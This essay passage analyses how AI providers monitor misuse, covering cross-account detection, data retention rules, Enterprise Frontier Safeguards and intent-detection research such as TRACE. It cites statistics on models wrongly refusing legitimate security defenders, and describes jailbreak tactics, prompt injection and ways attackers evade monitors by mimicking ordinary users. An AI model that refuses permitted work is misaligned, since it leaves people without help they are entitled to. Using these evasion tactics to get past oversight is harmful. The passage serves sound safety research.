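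A summary may keep or omit the company's name, depending on its purpose. Clio instructs the model to leave out identifying details, and it drops groups with too few users. Both steps protect privacy, but they also make Clio better at finding thousands of accounts that do the same thing than at finding one intruder. A summary for security monitoring would have to keep the company's name, so it would also reveal more about harmless users.

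Summaries can also add claims that are not in the original text. For example, a model might write that the user "wanted to get around the second login step" when the user only asked a question about it. A model that reads only the summaries cannot notice the mistake, so reviewers need access to the original text before they act on a summary.

Summaries currently supplement other checks. Anthropic runs several classifiers during a conversation, each a Claude model specially prompted or trained to detect one type of violation, and combines them with human review. It also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's own investigators identified the accounts, and Anthropic produced a summary for each. Anthropic found that high-risk actors now stand out less by their technical skill than by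 how they coordinate tools and tasks. Such coordination is hard to see in a single session.

### What tied real operations together

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of its subjects show how investigators connect activity that single-session monitoring would reveal only in pieces.

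Anthropic associates one group, which it calls GTG-20006, with Russian espionage. It identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic bases the attribution partly on a Russian-speaking operator's online alias, the group's methods and its choice of targets, especially Ukrainian institutions and makers of military drones. Public reports support the attribution by linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group, and in July 2026 Microsoft itself described one of the methods that Anthropic observed. Anthropic says only that its attribution "is consistent with" the public reports, not that it has proved the connection.

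The link is less certain for GTG-50014, Anthropic's name for several clusters of suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic says the affiliates seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but concludes from their approaches and objectives that they belong to one operation. Other criminals also steal data and demand money for it, so a shared objective is not strong evidence. Shared methods are also becoming weaker evidence. Anthropic notes that anyone can download software that reproduces much of the structure of an automated attack, and that investigators can no longer reliably identify who is behind an operation by its sophistication.

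The same case shows that grouping traffic by account can mislead. The attackers stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack further organisations and continue projects they had already begun, including an online shop for stolen payment cards. A monitor that grouped traffic by key would have attributed all this to the company. The continuing projects link the traffic to the attackers more reliably, because the company's own staff would be unlikely to build such a shop. A monitor could detect that link only by comparing tasks across accounts.

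The third subject is illicit distillation. Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The September report accused seven laboratories based in China. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station, Anthropic linked the largest campaign to operators connected with Alibaba.

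Distillation is the clearest case for monitoring across accounts. A single exchange may be an ordinary coding or reasoning task, and even 670 exchanges may come from a busy programmer. Whether they are a violation depends on who is asking and what they do with the answers. In February, Anthropic relied on synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, network addresses and data attached to the requests, so most of the evidence came from outside the text of the conversations. Such evidence can show that the accounts acted together. Investigators can only infer that the operators trained a model on the answers, but the volume and repetitive structure of the requests make this plausible.

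These cases are weak evidence of how often monitors find misuse that is split over sessions or accounts, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and a threat report can only include operations that somebody detected.

### The 30-day rule

Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic processed their prompts and responses without storing them. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers. Without the text, these results can reveal an account that is flagged many times, but the five login questions would appear only as five results marked harmless.

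On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* requires all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Little changed for consumer plan users, because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes.

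Anthropic justified the rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. In one example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests checks each variation separately and fails as soon as one gets past it, while a monitor with storage can detect the repetition long before that. The other examples, state espionage and data extortion, involve many different tasks and are harder to recognise.

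Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could do this, using software that blocked copying and recorded every access in a log they couldn't alter.

Many customers still objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their reasons. If a company lets another firm hold its data, it may have to notify all its own customers and change contracts. Rules also restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. A bank might therefore be barred from letting Anthropic's reviewers read a flagged conversation, even if it trusted them.

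On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from enterprises. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. EFS entered public beta in late November, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

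The 30-day rule is still in force. Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies it to six models, including the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and offers eligible organisations EFS as an alternative.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS separates three jobs that Anthropic did under the June rule: storing the conversations, searching them for misuse and reviewing what the search finds. The customer takes over the storage and the review, while the search stays with the provider. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and Anthropic's announcement describe the following steps:

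1. An employee or an AI agent at the customer's company sends a request, and Claude answers it.
2. The prompt and the response go to storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the log of who opened what.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or signs that someone is using stolen credentials.
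4. If they find a pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case. The customer's security team can fetch it from its storage or through a programming interface and add it to the system in which it collects other security alerts.
5. The customer's staff investigate and decide what to do.

Once the data are in the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Their employees cannot read the conversations, and the companies do not use them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards itself, and the data never leave its environment.

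The customer can adopt only part of the scheme, since Anthropic's announcement lists customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses requests for later batch processing, and its service for hosted AI agents doesn't run, because both have to store data on Anthropic's side.

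The length of the window determines how far apart the parts of an attack can be for the monitor to link them. Anthropic does not state the length in its announcement. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. If they can choose a very short retention period, they could unintentionally weaken detection.

### What an investigator can conclude from a Safety Case

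A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so a company can send it through its usual alert systems without exposing confidential text to everyone who can read the alerts. But an investigator who has only the case cannot check the judgement behind it.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's article lists the fields that a Safety Case does contain. To be of much use, it would need at least these:

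| Field | What the investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Type of suspected misuse | decide how urgent the case is and who should handle it |
| Accounts or access keys | find out whose they are and whether someone has stolen them |
| First and last time of the activity | compare it with work schedules and other security alerts |
| Identifiers of the requests | open the conversations behind the alert |
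| Reason for the connection | check whether the requests really belong together |
| Confidence or severity | rank the case against others |

The identifiers matter most because an investigator whose company permits it can use them to look up the conversations, either in the EFS storage or in the application's own log, and read what the user asked. Without them, the investigator knows only that an automated system found a suspicious pattern in some account's traffic, and would have to search that account's history for it. A stated reason would also help, because a person can check a claim such as "these five requests concern the same login system" but not a bare category such as "cyber misuse".

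Suppose the login questions produce a case at a bank. The case alone shows that one account, or several, sent requests that the monitor considered related and risky. It doesn't show that the same person sent them, that the answers contained anything useful to an intruder, or that anyone meant harm. The bank's investigators can find out more than Anthropic could, because they can look up whose account it is, check whether someone assigned that person a security review, and ask their manager. Sending the case to the customer is therefore a better way to tell an administrator from an intruder than a review by the provider's staff, who have only the transcript.

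It works less well for attacks on several customers. Anthropic says in its announcement that EFS can detect activity across sessions and accounts, but not whether it connects accounts at different companies. If it doesn't, an intruder who uses stolen keys from five companies would produce at most five separate cases, and each security team would see only the activity on its own company's keys. The investigators who connected the operations in the September report could compare traffic from many customers.

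The arrangement also depends on the customer being honest. If the company itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organisations, which should exclude most fraudulent accounts, but a vetted company can still have a corrupt administrator. A provider could reduce this risk by blocking the most serious activity automatically.

Even an honest customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Since most alarms about rare misuse are false, this may be a lot of work for a large company. Anthropic also loses some of the feedback it would get from reviewing the cases itself. If a customer dismisses a hundred false alarms without reporting them, the developers don't learn that the monitor needs correcting.

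### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, a month before EFS. Willing describes it as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs, and The Stack reports that customers can store the data on their own infrastructure. Two competing providers reached similar compromises within weeks, which suggests that business customers would not let providers store their data, and that both companies considered it too risky to monitor their strongest models one request at a time.

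*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recommends that customers ask any provider where it stores their data, for how long, and what it does with the data. A security team also needs to know what evidence comes with an alert, because a customer can have full control over its data and still receive alerts that it can't evaluate.

Brown and colleagues take an example from one of OpenAI's threat reports, about people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, which are ordinary requests. A monitor could not have found the fraud in a single letter. According to Brown and colleagues, the provider had to compare sequences of requests from many users. As with distillation, the repetition across accounts was stronger evidence than anything in the text.

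Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigates break-ins at other organisations. Its report *AI risk and resilience* (2026) combines observations from that work with those of Google's threat researchers. An investigator who starts from a break-in knows that an attack took place and looks for the AI involved, while a model provider starts from prompts and often has to guess what happened outside the conversation. The report describes the same shift as Anthropic does, from attackers who ask a chatbot for advice to attackers who let AI agents carry out several stages of an attack. Because Mandiant and Anthropic see different parts of an attack, their agreement is better evidence than two reports based on prompts alone would be.

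Combining both kinds of evidence would also make links more reliable. If a victim's records show when an intruder entered and which tools they used, a provider can search for matching sessions, but only if it or its customer still has them.

### Is the gain in detection worth the cost in privacy?

One reason to store conversations is that a monitor with no record of past sessions cannot find an attack that no single session reveals. The attackers with the stolen access key used it for about three weeks, so a month of storage can cover a good part of a real operation. For the most dangerous uses, such as biological weapons, even a rare success might justify storing many harmless conversations.

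The rarity of misuse is also a reason not to store conversations, since nearly all of them are harmless and some contain legal advice, medical details or business secrets. Stored data can leak, and courts can order a company to hand it over. Users who know the provider keeps everything may also avoid asking about an illness or a conflict at work.

Anthropic can also keep some data for longer than thirty days. A later version of the June policy exempts data from deletion if Anthropic's automated systems have flagged them, and Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. Most flags for rare misuse are wrong, so many of the conversations it keeps longest may come from harmless users whose work resembles an attack, such as the administrator with the login questions. It is unclear how this exception fits with Anthropic's promise to keep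 no copies under EFS, which the same documentation treats as a form of zero retention.

EFS reduces some of these drawbacks, but it protects a customer company's confidentiality more than its employees' privacy. The provider no longer holds a large collection of its customers' conversations, and the provider's staff cannot read them. However, the conversations still exist, an automated system still analyses all of them, and the employer can now read what its employees asked. For an employee who asked Claude about a dispute with a manager, storage by the employer may be worse than storage by Anthropic.

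It is hard to say how much storing the data improves detection. Neither the June policy nor the September announcement gives the number of attacks that Anthropic found only because it had stored the data. Readers can't get that number from the September threat report either, because all its cases except one, which involved illicit distillation, were on older or smaller models that the 30-day rule does not cover. Anthropic could measure the gain by rerunning its monitors on confirmed cases with one day, one week and one month of history. If a week were enough to find nearly all of them, the remaining three weeks of storage would be hard to justify.

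## Can a monitor tell what a user is trying to do?

The bank's investigators can ask a manager whether anyone ordered a security review, but a monitor that reads only the conversation lacks that information. If an administrator and an intruder produce the same transcript, the monitor will give both the same score, however good it is.

### One transcript, two purposes

A monitor's score for a transcript can express at most the share of malicious users among everyone who produces that transcript. Suppose 50 users produce the same transcript and one of them is malicious. A perfectly calibrated monitor gives each of them a score of 0.02. The provider can then either refuse all 50, including the 49 harmless ones, or help all 50, including the malicious one.

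A larger model or more training data could make the estimate of 1 in 50 more accurate, but neither could identify the malicious user. If a provider blocked a random half of the 50 users instead of all of them, it would on average stop half as many malicious users and refuse half as many harmless ones, so it would still refuse 49 harmless users for each malicious one it stopped. Blocking everyone is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

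The same argument limits how well a detector can do even when transcripts differ. Suppose a share s of malicious users write sessions that follow exactly the same patterns as harmless ones. A monitor with a false-positive rate of f flags that group no more often than it flags harmless users, so

recall ≤ (1 − s) + s · f.

If s is 0.6 and f is 1%, recall cannot exceed 40.6%. Attackers can partly control s by studying how ordinary users ask about a subject and copying them.

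Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls requests of this kind the grey zone. One example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, pairs the same everyday question, such as how to check someone's academic achievements, with a harmless and a malicious scenario.

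OpenAI allowed for such cases when it developed the output-based training for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues published the instructions for a model that grades user intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. One of their examples of unclear intent is a request for code to get back into one's own account, which could also be used to get into someone else's. The login session would belong in this middle level too, since a choice between only "benign" and "malicious" would be a guess.

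### TRACE: two readings of the same conversation

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, make a model consider both possibilities before it answers. TRACE is not a separate monitor. It is a chat model trained to write a hidden assessment of the conversation before each response, in four steps:

1. It lists any of eleven cues, with the turns in which they appear. Among them are gradual escalation, claims of authority, splitting a task into parts, fictional framing and using an earlier refusal as leverage.
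2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading and for a malicious one, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the whole conversation a score from 1 to 5.
4. It chooses the action that belongs to that score.

| Score | Conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | answer in full |
| 2 | sensitive but harmless | answer in full |
| 3 | heading towards harm, but the latest request needs no harmful content | answer in general terms |
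| 4 | disguised request that needs harmful content | decline |
| 5 | openly harmful | decline |

The plausibility scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an ambiguous conversation can get 6 for both the malicious and the harmless reading. When the malicious reading scored 5 or 6, the model went from mostly declining to mostly answering as the harmless reading's score rose from 2 to 8.

One cue, "academic pretext", covers research, journalism and education given as a reason. The model should mark it only when the request would look suspicious without that reason and the answer would be just as useful to someone with a harmful aim. This rule is more careful than distrusting everyone who mentions research, but it also fits a real journalist investigating how a fraud works.

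Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 harmless ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments that the model learned to imitate. They tested it with seven automated attack methods on 120 harmful aims. STAIR, the strongest alternative, also reasons before it answers.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered in full |
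|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE reduced successful attacks by about four fifths without refusing more of the harmless prompts. The same training had almost the same effect on another model, Qwen3-8B, where attack success fell from 77.0% to 13.8%. Two of the seven attack methods were absent from the training data, and with TRACE they succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time.

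In a second experiment, Miah and colleagues trained a version with a simpler reward, based mainly on how harmful the response was, and left the sensitive but harmless conversations out of the second training stage. One attack method succeeded 0.8% of the time against this version, compared with 20.8% for the full version. But the simpler version also refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in the larger of the two test collections, compared with 7.0% for the full version. A low attack success rate therefore does not show that a model has recognised a user's purpose, because a model can easily learn to refuse more prompts instead. Both versions kept the hidden assessment, so the experiment does not show how much the cues and the two readings contribute.

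The harmless test prompts were single messages that sound dangerous but aren't. They did not include the harder case of a long, harmless conversation that moves step by step into a sensitive subject, as a security review does. Miah and colleagues trained on such conversations, but these results do not measure how often TRACE refuses them.

The purposes in the test were also easier to identify than those of real users. Each attacker pursued an aim from a list of harmful requests, so it eventually had to get harmful content out of the model. The line between scores 3 and 4 depends on whether a natural answer would have to contain such content, so TRACE is partly a judgement about the answer. For the login session, it might find no cues, rate the harmless reading 7 and the malicious one 4, and answer in full, whether the user was the administrator or the intruder.

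### Asking a model for the real intent

In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct method. Their User Intent Analyzer uses a language model to decide from the conversation history whether the user wants help with malicious activities. They instruct the model to judge the ["real underlying intent rather than superficial patterns"] and warn it that users may fake benign intent. The model votes several times. If neither answer leads by at least two votes, the model gets the request again with the competing reasons.

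Zhao and colleagues used the analyser to filter requests to GPT-4.1 mini and ran two strong automated attacks on four sets of harmful aims. The attacks succeeded in 77% to 98% of cases without the filter and 48% to 78% with it, depending on the attack and the set. The filter reduced the average success rate from 89% to 61%, so most attacks still succeeded.

Voting makes the verdict more consistent, but it adds no evidence. Suppose the model calls the login session benign 70% of the time. A majority of five independent votes would then call it benign 84% of the time, whether the user was an administrator or an intruder.

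A model can also err by blocking too many harmless dialogues. According to the TurnGate (2026) project page, Intention Analysis with GPT-OSS-120B blocked 95.5% of Shen and colleagues' harmful dialogues, but also 97.7% of the harmless ones. Reporting only its recall would make it look like an excellent detector of intent.

Models also react to wording that has nothing to do with the user's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents the same task in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, and adds paraphrases of the ambiguous one. Small changes in wording often changed how models handled the ambiguous version, even though the purpose stayed the same.

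### Intent Profiles: what the agent is for

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), reports a large gain from taking "intent" into account. Here "intent" means the purpose for which a company deployed an AI agent, not the user's intent, and the study examines whether a request fits that purpose. A travel-planning agent does not need to process the text of a cyberattack, but a security agent may exist to analyse such texts.

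A language model first writes an Intent Profile for each agent, based on the company's policies, the agent's role and its technical configuration. If these conflict, company policy comes first and the configuration last. The profile states the agent's mission, its permitted tasks, how it may use its tools, which data it may use and what it must not do. A classifier then reads the request alongside the profile and chooses one of four labels:

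- benign, if the request fits the profile
- out of scope, if it doesn't fit but the user is not attacking anything
- abusive, if the user deliberately tries to turn the agent to another use
- malicious, if the request has an explicit attack objective

Copty and colleagues tested the classifier on 887 generated interactions with 35 agents. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels.

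| Information besides the interaction | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Raw policies and configuration | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| Intent Profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

The profile raised macro-F1 by 34 points over the raw documents, although it contains only information extracted from them. The same classifier evidently used the information much better when it was organised. An F1 of 8% is surprisingly low for a capable model with the agent's full configuration, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

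Half of the 34 points come from the "out of scope" label, which by definition covers users who mean no harm. The profile mainly helps the monitor recognise requests that don't belong in the application. In a recipe application, the login questions would be out of scope whether the administrator or the intruder asked them. In an assistant for a company's IT staff, the same questions would count as benign, even from an intruder who had stolen an employee's password.

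Copty and colleagues treat the user's intent as untrusted input that a monitor compares with the profile, because it may be legitimate, mistaken or malicious. Two of their labels still require a judgement about the user, since "abusive" means a deliberate attempt. In the test, the researchers chose each label first and had a model write an interaction to match, so the text was supposed to reveal what the user wanted. They rejected samples that gave too little evidence for their label, but interactions with real users may not contain enough evidence to judge intent.

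A second experiment used recorded agent runs in which attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent read. Profiles also improved detection in these runs, raising the AUC from 0.897 for the raw configuration to 0.949. But this experiment treats the user as trustworthy and the outside material as the threat, so it provides no evidence about malicious users.

### Judging what the answers enable

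If a provider cannot determine a user's purpose from the text, it can use a test that doesn't depend on purpose. TurnGate judges whether the answers are enough to enable harm, and SpecGuard checks only whether the facts of the dialogue match its rules. Both would treat two users with the same transcript alike, and a provider could use either without accusing anyone of a bad motive.

This approach still refuses the 49 harmless users, but on the grounds that the answer is too dangerous to give to anyone who asks this way. That is easy to defend for instructions that could be used to kill many people and that few users need, but much harder for knowledge that professionals use every day.

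Anthropic had to draw this line for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, and sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, hiding from security software, moving stolen data | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, bypassing a login | block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
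| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | IT administration, log analysis, security training | allow |

The first category depends on how much a technique benefits attackers compared with defenders, not on who is asking. Anthropic blocks the prohibited techniques because of their potential harm, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic concedes that content is not enough to separate legitimate from harmful work, and that the difference lies in context: ["who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"] For example, a penetration tester does the same things as an intruder, but with the owner's permission.

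A monitor that judges answers also fails to catch misuse of ordinary help, such as the cover letters written for job applicants with false identities. The harm was in the deception, not in anything the letters enabled.

### Stated reasons that nobody can check

Many users explain their purpose without being asked, and a monitor could ask the rest, but an intruder can type "I am authorised to test this system" as easily as an administrator can. The value of this claim as evidence depends on how often harmless and malicious users each make it. If 30% of harmless users and 60% of malicious ones claim authorisation, the claim doubles the odds of malice. The probability that someone in the group of 50 is malicious then rises from 2% to 3.9%. A monitor that took this into account would be correct on average, but it would penalise honest users for explaining themselves.

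Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests from people defending computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams sent while defending live systems in an American competition. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B together refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive answers as refusals.

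| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| With words such as "exploit", no authorisation stated | 28.7% |
| With such words and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for riskier things, which would explain part of the difference. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorisation and left the tasks the same. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have caused much of the increase. The overall rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts contained such a statement, which makes the exact percentages uncertain. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

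None of the students were attackers, so their prompts cannot show whether claims of authorisation are more common among malicious users. They do show that a model that assumes so can hurt legitimate users. In the test by Linder and colleagues, models carried out or refused identical actions depending on the reason given. A stated reason can therefore help or hurt a user even though no one has checked whether it is true.

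### Evidence from outside the conversation

Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials instead of judging the reasons they give. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each requires. In biology, for example, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing would require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would identify the category of each answer, and if the user lacked the necessary credential, the system would refuse and explain which one is needed. When the classifier is unsure, the system could allow the answer and log the exchange more closely.

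A credential gets around the identical-transcript limit because it is not part of the transcript. As an example with invented figures, suppose 50,000 people send the same questions and 1,000 of those people are malicious. Suppose 80% of the harmless users and 4% of the malicious ones hold a credential.

| Users | Harmless | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
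| With a credential | 39,200 | 40 | 0.1% |
| Without a credential | 9,800 | 960 | 8.9% |

If the provider refuses only users without a credential, it stops 96% of the malicious users and refuses about 10 harmless users for each malicious one it stops, instead of 49. A monitor could not achieve this by analyzing the text better.

The gain from checking credentials depends on how few malicious users can get them. Proof of identity excludes few of these users, since most criminals have identity documents. Wybitul gives it the more modest role of deterring some people and leaving a trail for investigators. A biosafety certificate or a signed contract for a penetration test is stronger evidence, because it shows that an institution has given the person a task. It still doesn't prove what the person will do with an answer, and someone who steals a verified account also gets its credentials.

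Verification is easiest to justify for answers that the provider would otherwise refuse to give, because legitimate users can gain access and lose nothing. It is harder to justify for answers that users can already get without it. Wybitul estimates that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and considers this acceptable. But that figure is an average over all users, and the rule might affect most of a biology student's questions.

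The proposal is an untested concept. It would also link real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could lose access. Wybitul suggests manual approval for them, which would help only if somebody handled the applications quickly.

### Waiting for later conduct

A provider can also let an ambiguous conversation continue and see whether the user does something only an attacker would do. TRACE's results suggest that many attackers eventually do. It flagged at least one cue in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and in 85% at the seventh. Part of this rise may be a selection effect. Several of the attack methods stop once they succeed, so the conversations that reached a seventh turn would mostly be those in which the attack had not yet succeeded.

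An attacker who gets useful answers has no reason to escalate. If the model names the exempt accounts in response to the fourth question about logins, the intruder can leave, and the next evidence will be the break-in. Waiting for more evidence is therefore reasonable when the harm is limited or takes many more steps, but not when one answer completes a dangerous plan.

Refusing first and watching the user's reaction would produce more evidence, but that evidence is hard to interpret. TRACE instructs the model to treat repeated reformulation after a refusal as a strong sign of an attack, even if the latest version is softer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests models with simulated users whose first request obscures a harmless goal. After an unhelpful answer, the user pushes back, rephrases the request or explains its purpose, and the test measures whether the model becomes helpful. Under TRACE's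 rule, a wrongful refusal can lead a harmless user to keep rephrasing, which then counts as a strong sign of an attack.

What a user does outside the conversation is better evidence of intent than what they ask in it. An attempt to log in to one of the exempt accounts an hour later would be much stronger evidence than a sixth question. The provider rarely sees such events, but the company under attack might.

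### When the purpose changes

All these methods treat a user's purpose as fixed throughout a conversation. Shen and colleagues gave every dialogue in their dataset a single harmful or harmless aim, and Miah and colleagues did the same for their attacks. A detector trained on such data has no examples of a student who starts with homework and is tempted to do something harmful halfway through, or of someone who asks for help with revenge and then changes their mind.

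A user's purpose can change between turns, so earlier turns are weaker evidence of what the user wants now. Ten harmless questions about chemistry are good evidence that the user meant no harm when asking them, but less good evidence about the eleventh. A monitor that gives the early turns full weight reacts too slowly to a user who turns malicious, but one that discounts them loses the history it needs to recognise a gradual attack.

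Some changes in intent leave no trace in the conversation. An administrator might ask the five login questions for a real security review, lose their job a month later and use the answers to get back in. A better reading of the conversation would not have helped, because every sign of a legitimate purpose was true at the time. The company could, however, have changed the exceptions and closed the account when the administrator left. Credentials likewise need an expiry date and a way to withdraw them.

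Users sometimes abandon a harmful aim partway through a conversation. SpecGuard's automata never leave the "alarm" state. This is correct for recording that a pattern occurred, but it would be unfair as a judgement about a user who stated a harmful aim in anger and dropped it two turns later.

### Who bears the errors?

False alarms mostly harm people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. The defenders therefore got the least help with some of their most urgent tasks. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated defence system may fail. Attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, although how much they gain depends on how capable that model is.

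Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably fine so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so even benign requests sometimes triggered a block. This may be the right choice for a very capable model, but it mainly hinders security professionals, while everyone else benefits.

There is less evidence about other groups. A journalist who asks how a fraud works often has no licence or certificate to prove that the question is for a story. TRACE's "academic pretext" cue mentions journalism, but Miah and colleagues do not measure how often it flags real journalists. Non-native speakers may also be flagged wrongly, because TRACE's obfuscation cue includes euphemisms and non-standard language, which could describe how someone writes in their third language. Miah and colleagues ran their attacks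 only in English and did not report errors by first language, so the size of this effect is unknown. If small changes in wording alter a model's answer, as *OpenSafeIntent* found, users who know fewer ways to phrase a question are at a disadvantage.

How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as how often the alarm is wrong. A refusal leaves a harmless user without an answer. The main system that Zhao and colleagues propose can do more harm, because it replaces refusals with fake answers that look harmful but contain nothing useful, so that automated attack programs register a success and stop. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of usefulness on ordinary instructions. But an administrator whose request the model would otherwise have wrongly refused now gets a misleading answer instead of a refusal.

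Accusing the user is worse still. If an alarm goes to the user's employer, as under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and 1 in 50 people with that transcript is malicious, the employer investigates 49 innocent employees for each guilty one. Most of the innocent employees cannot prove what they intended, because the only record is the transcript that raised the suspicion. Labeling the user malicious in the alert adds to the harm, because the monitor had no way to determine that.
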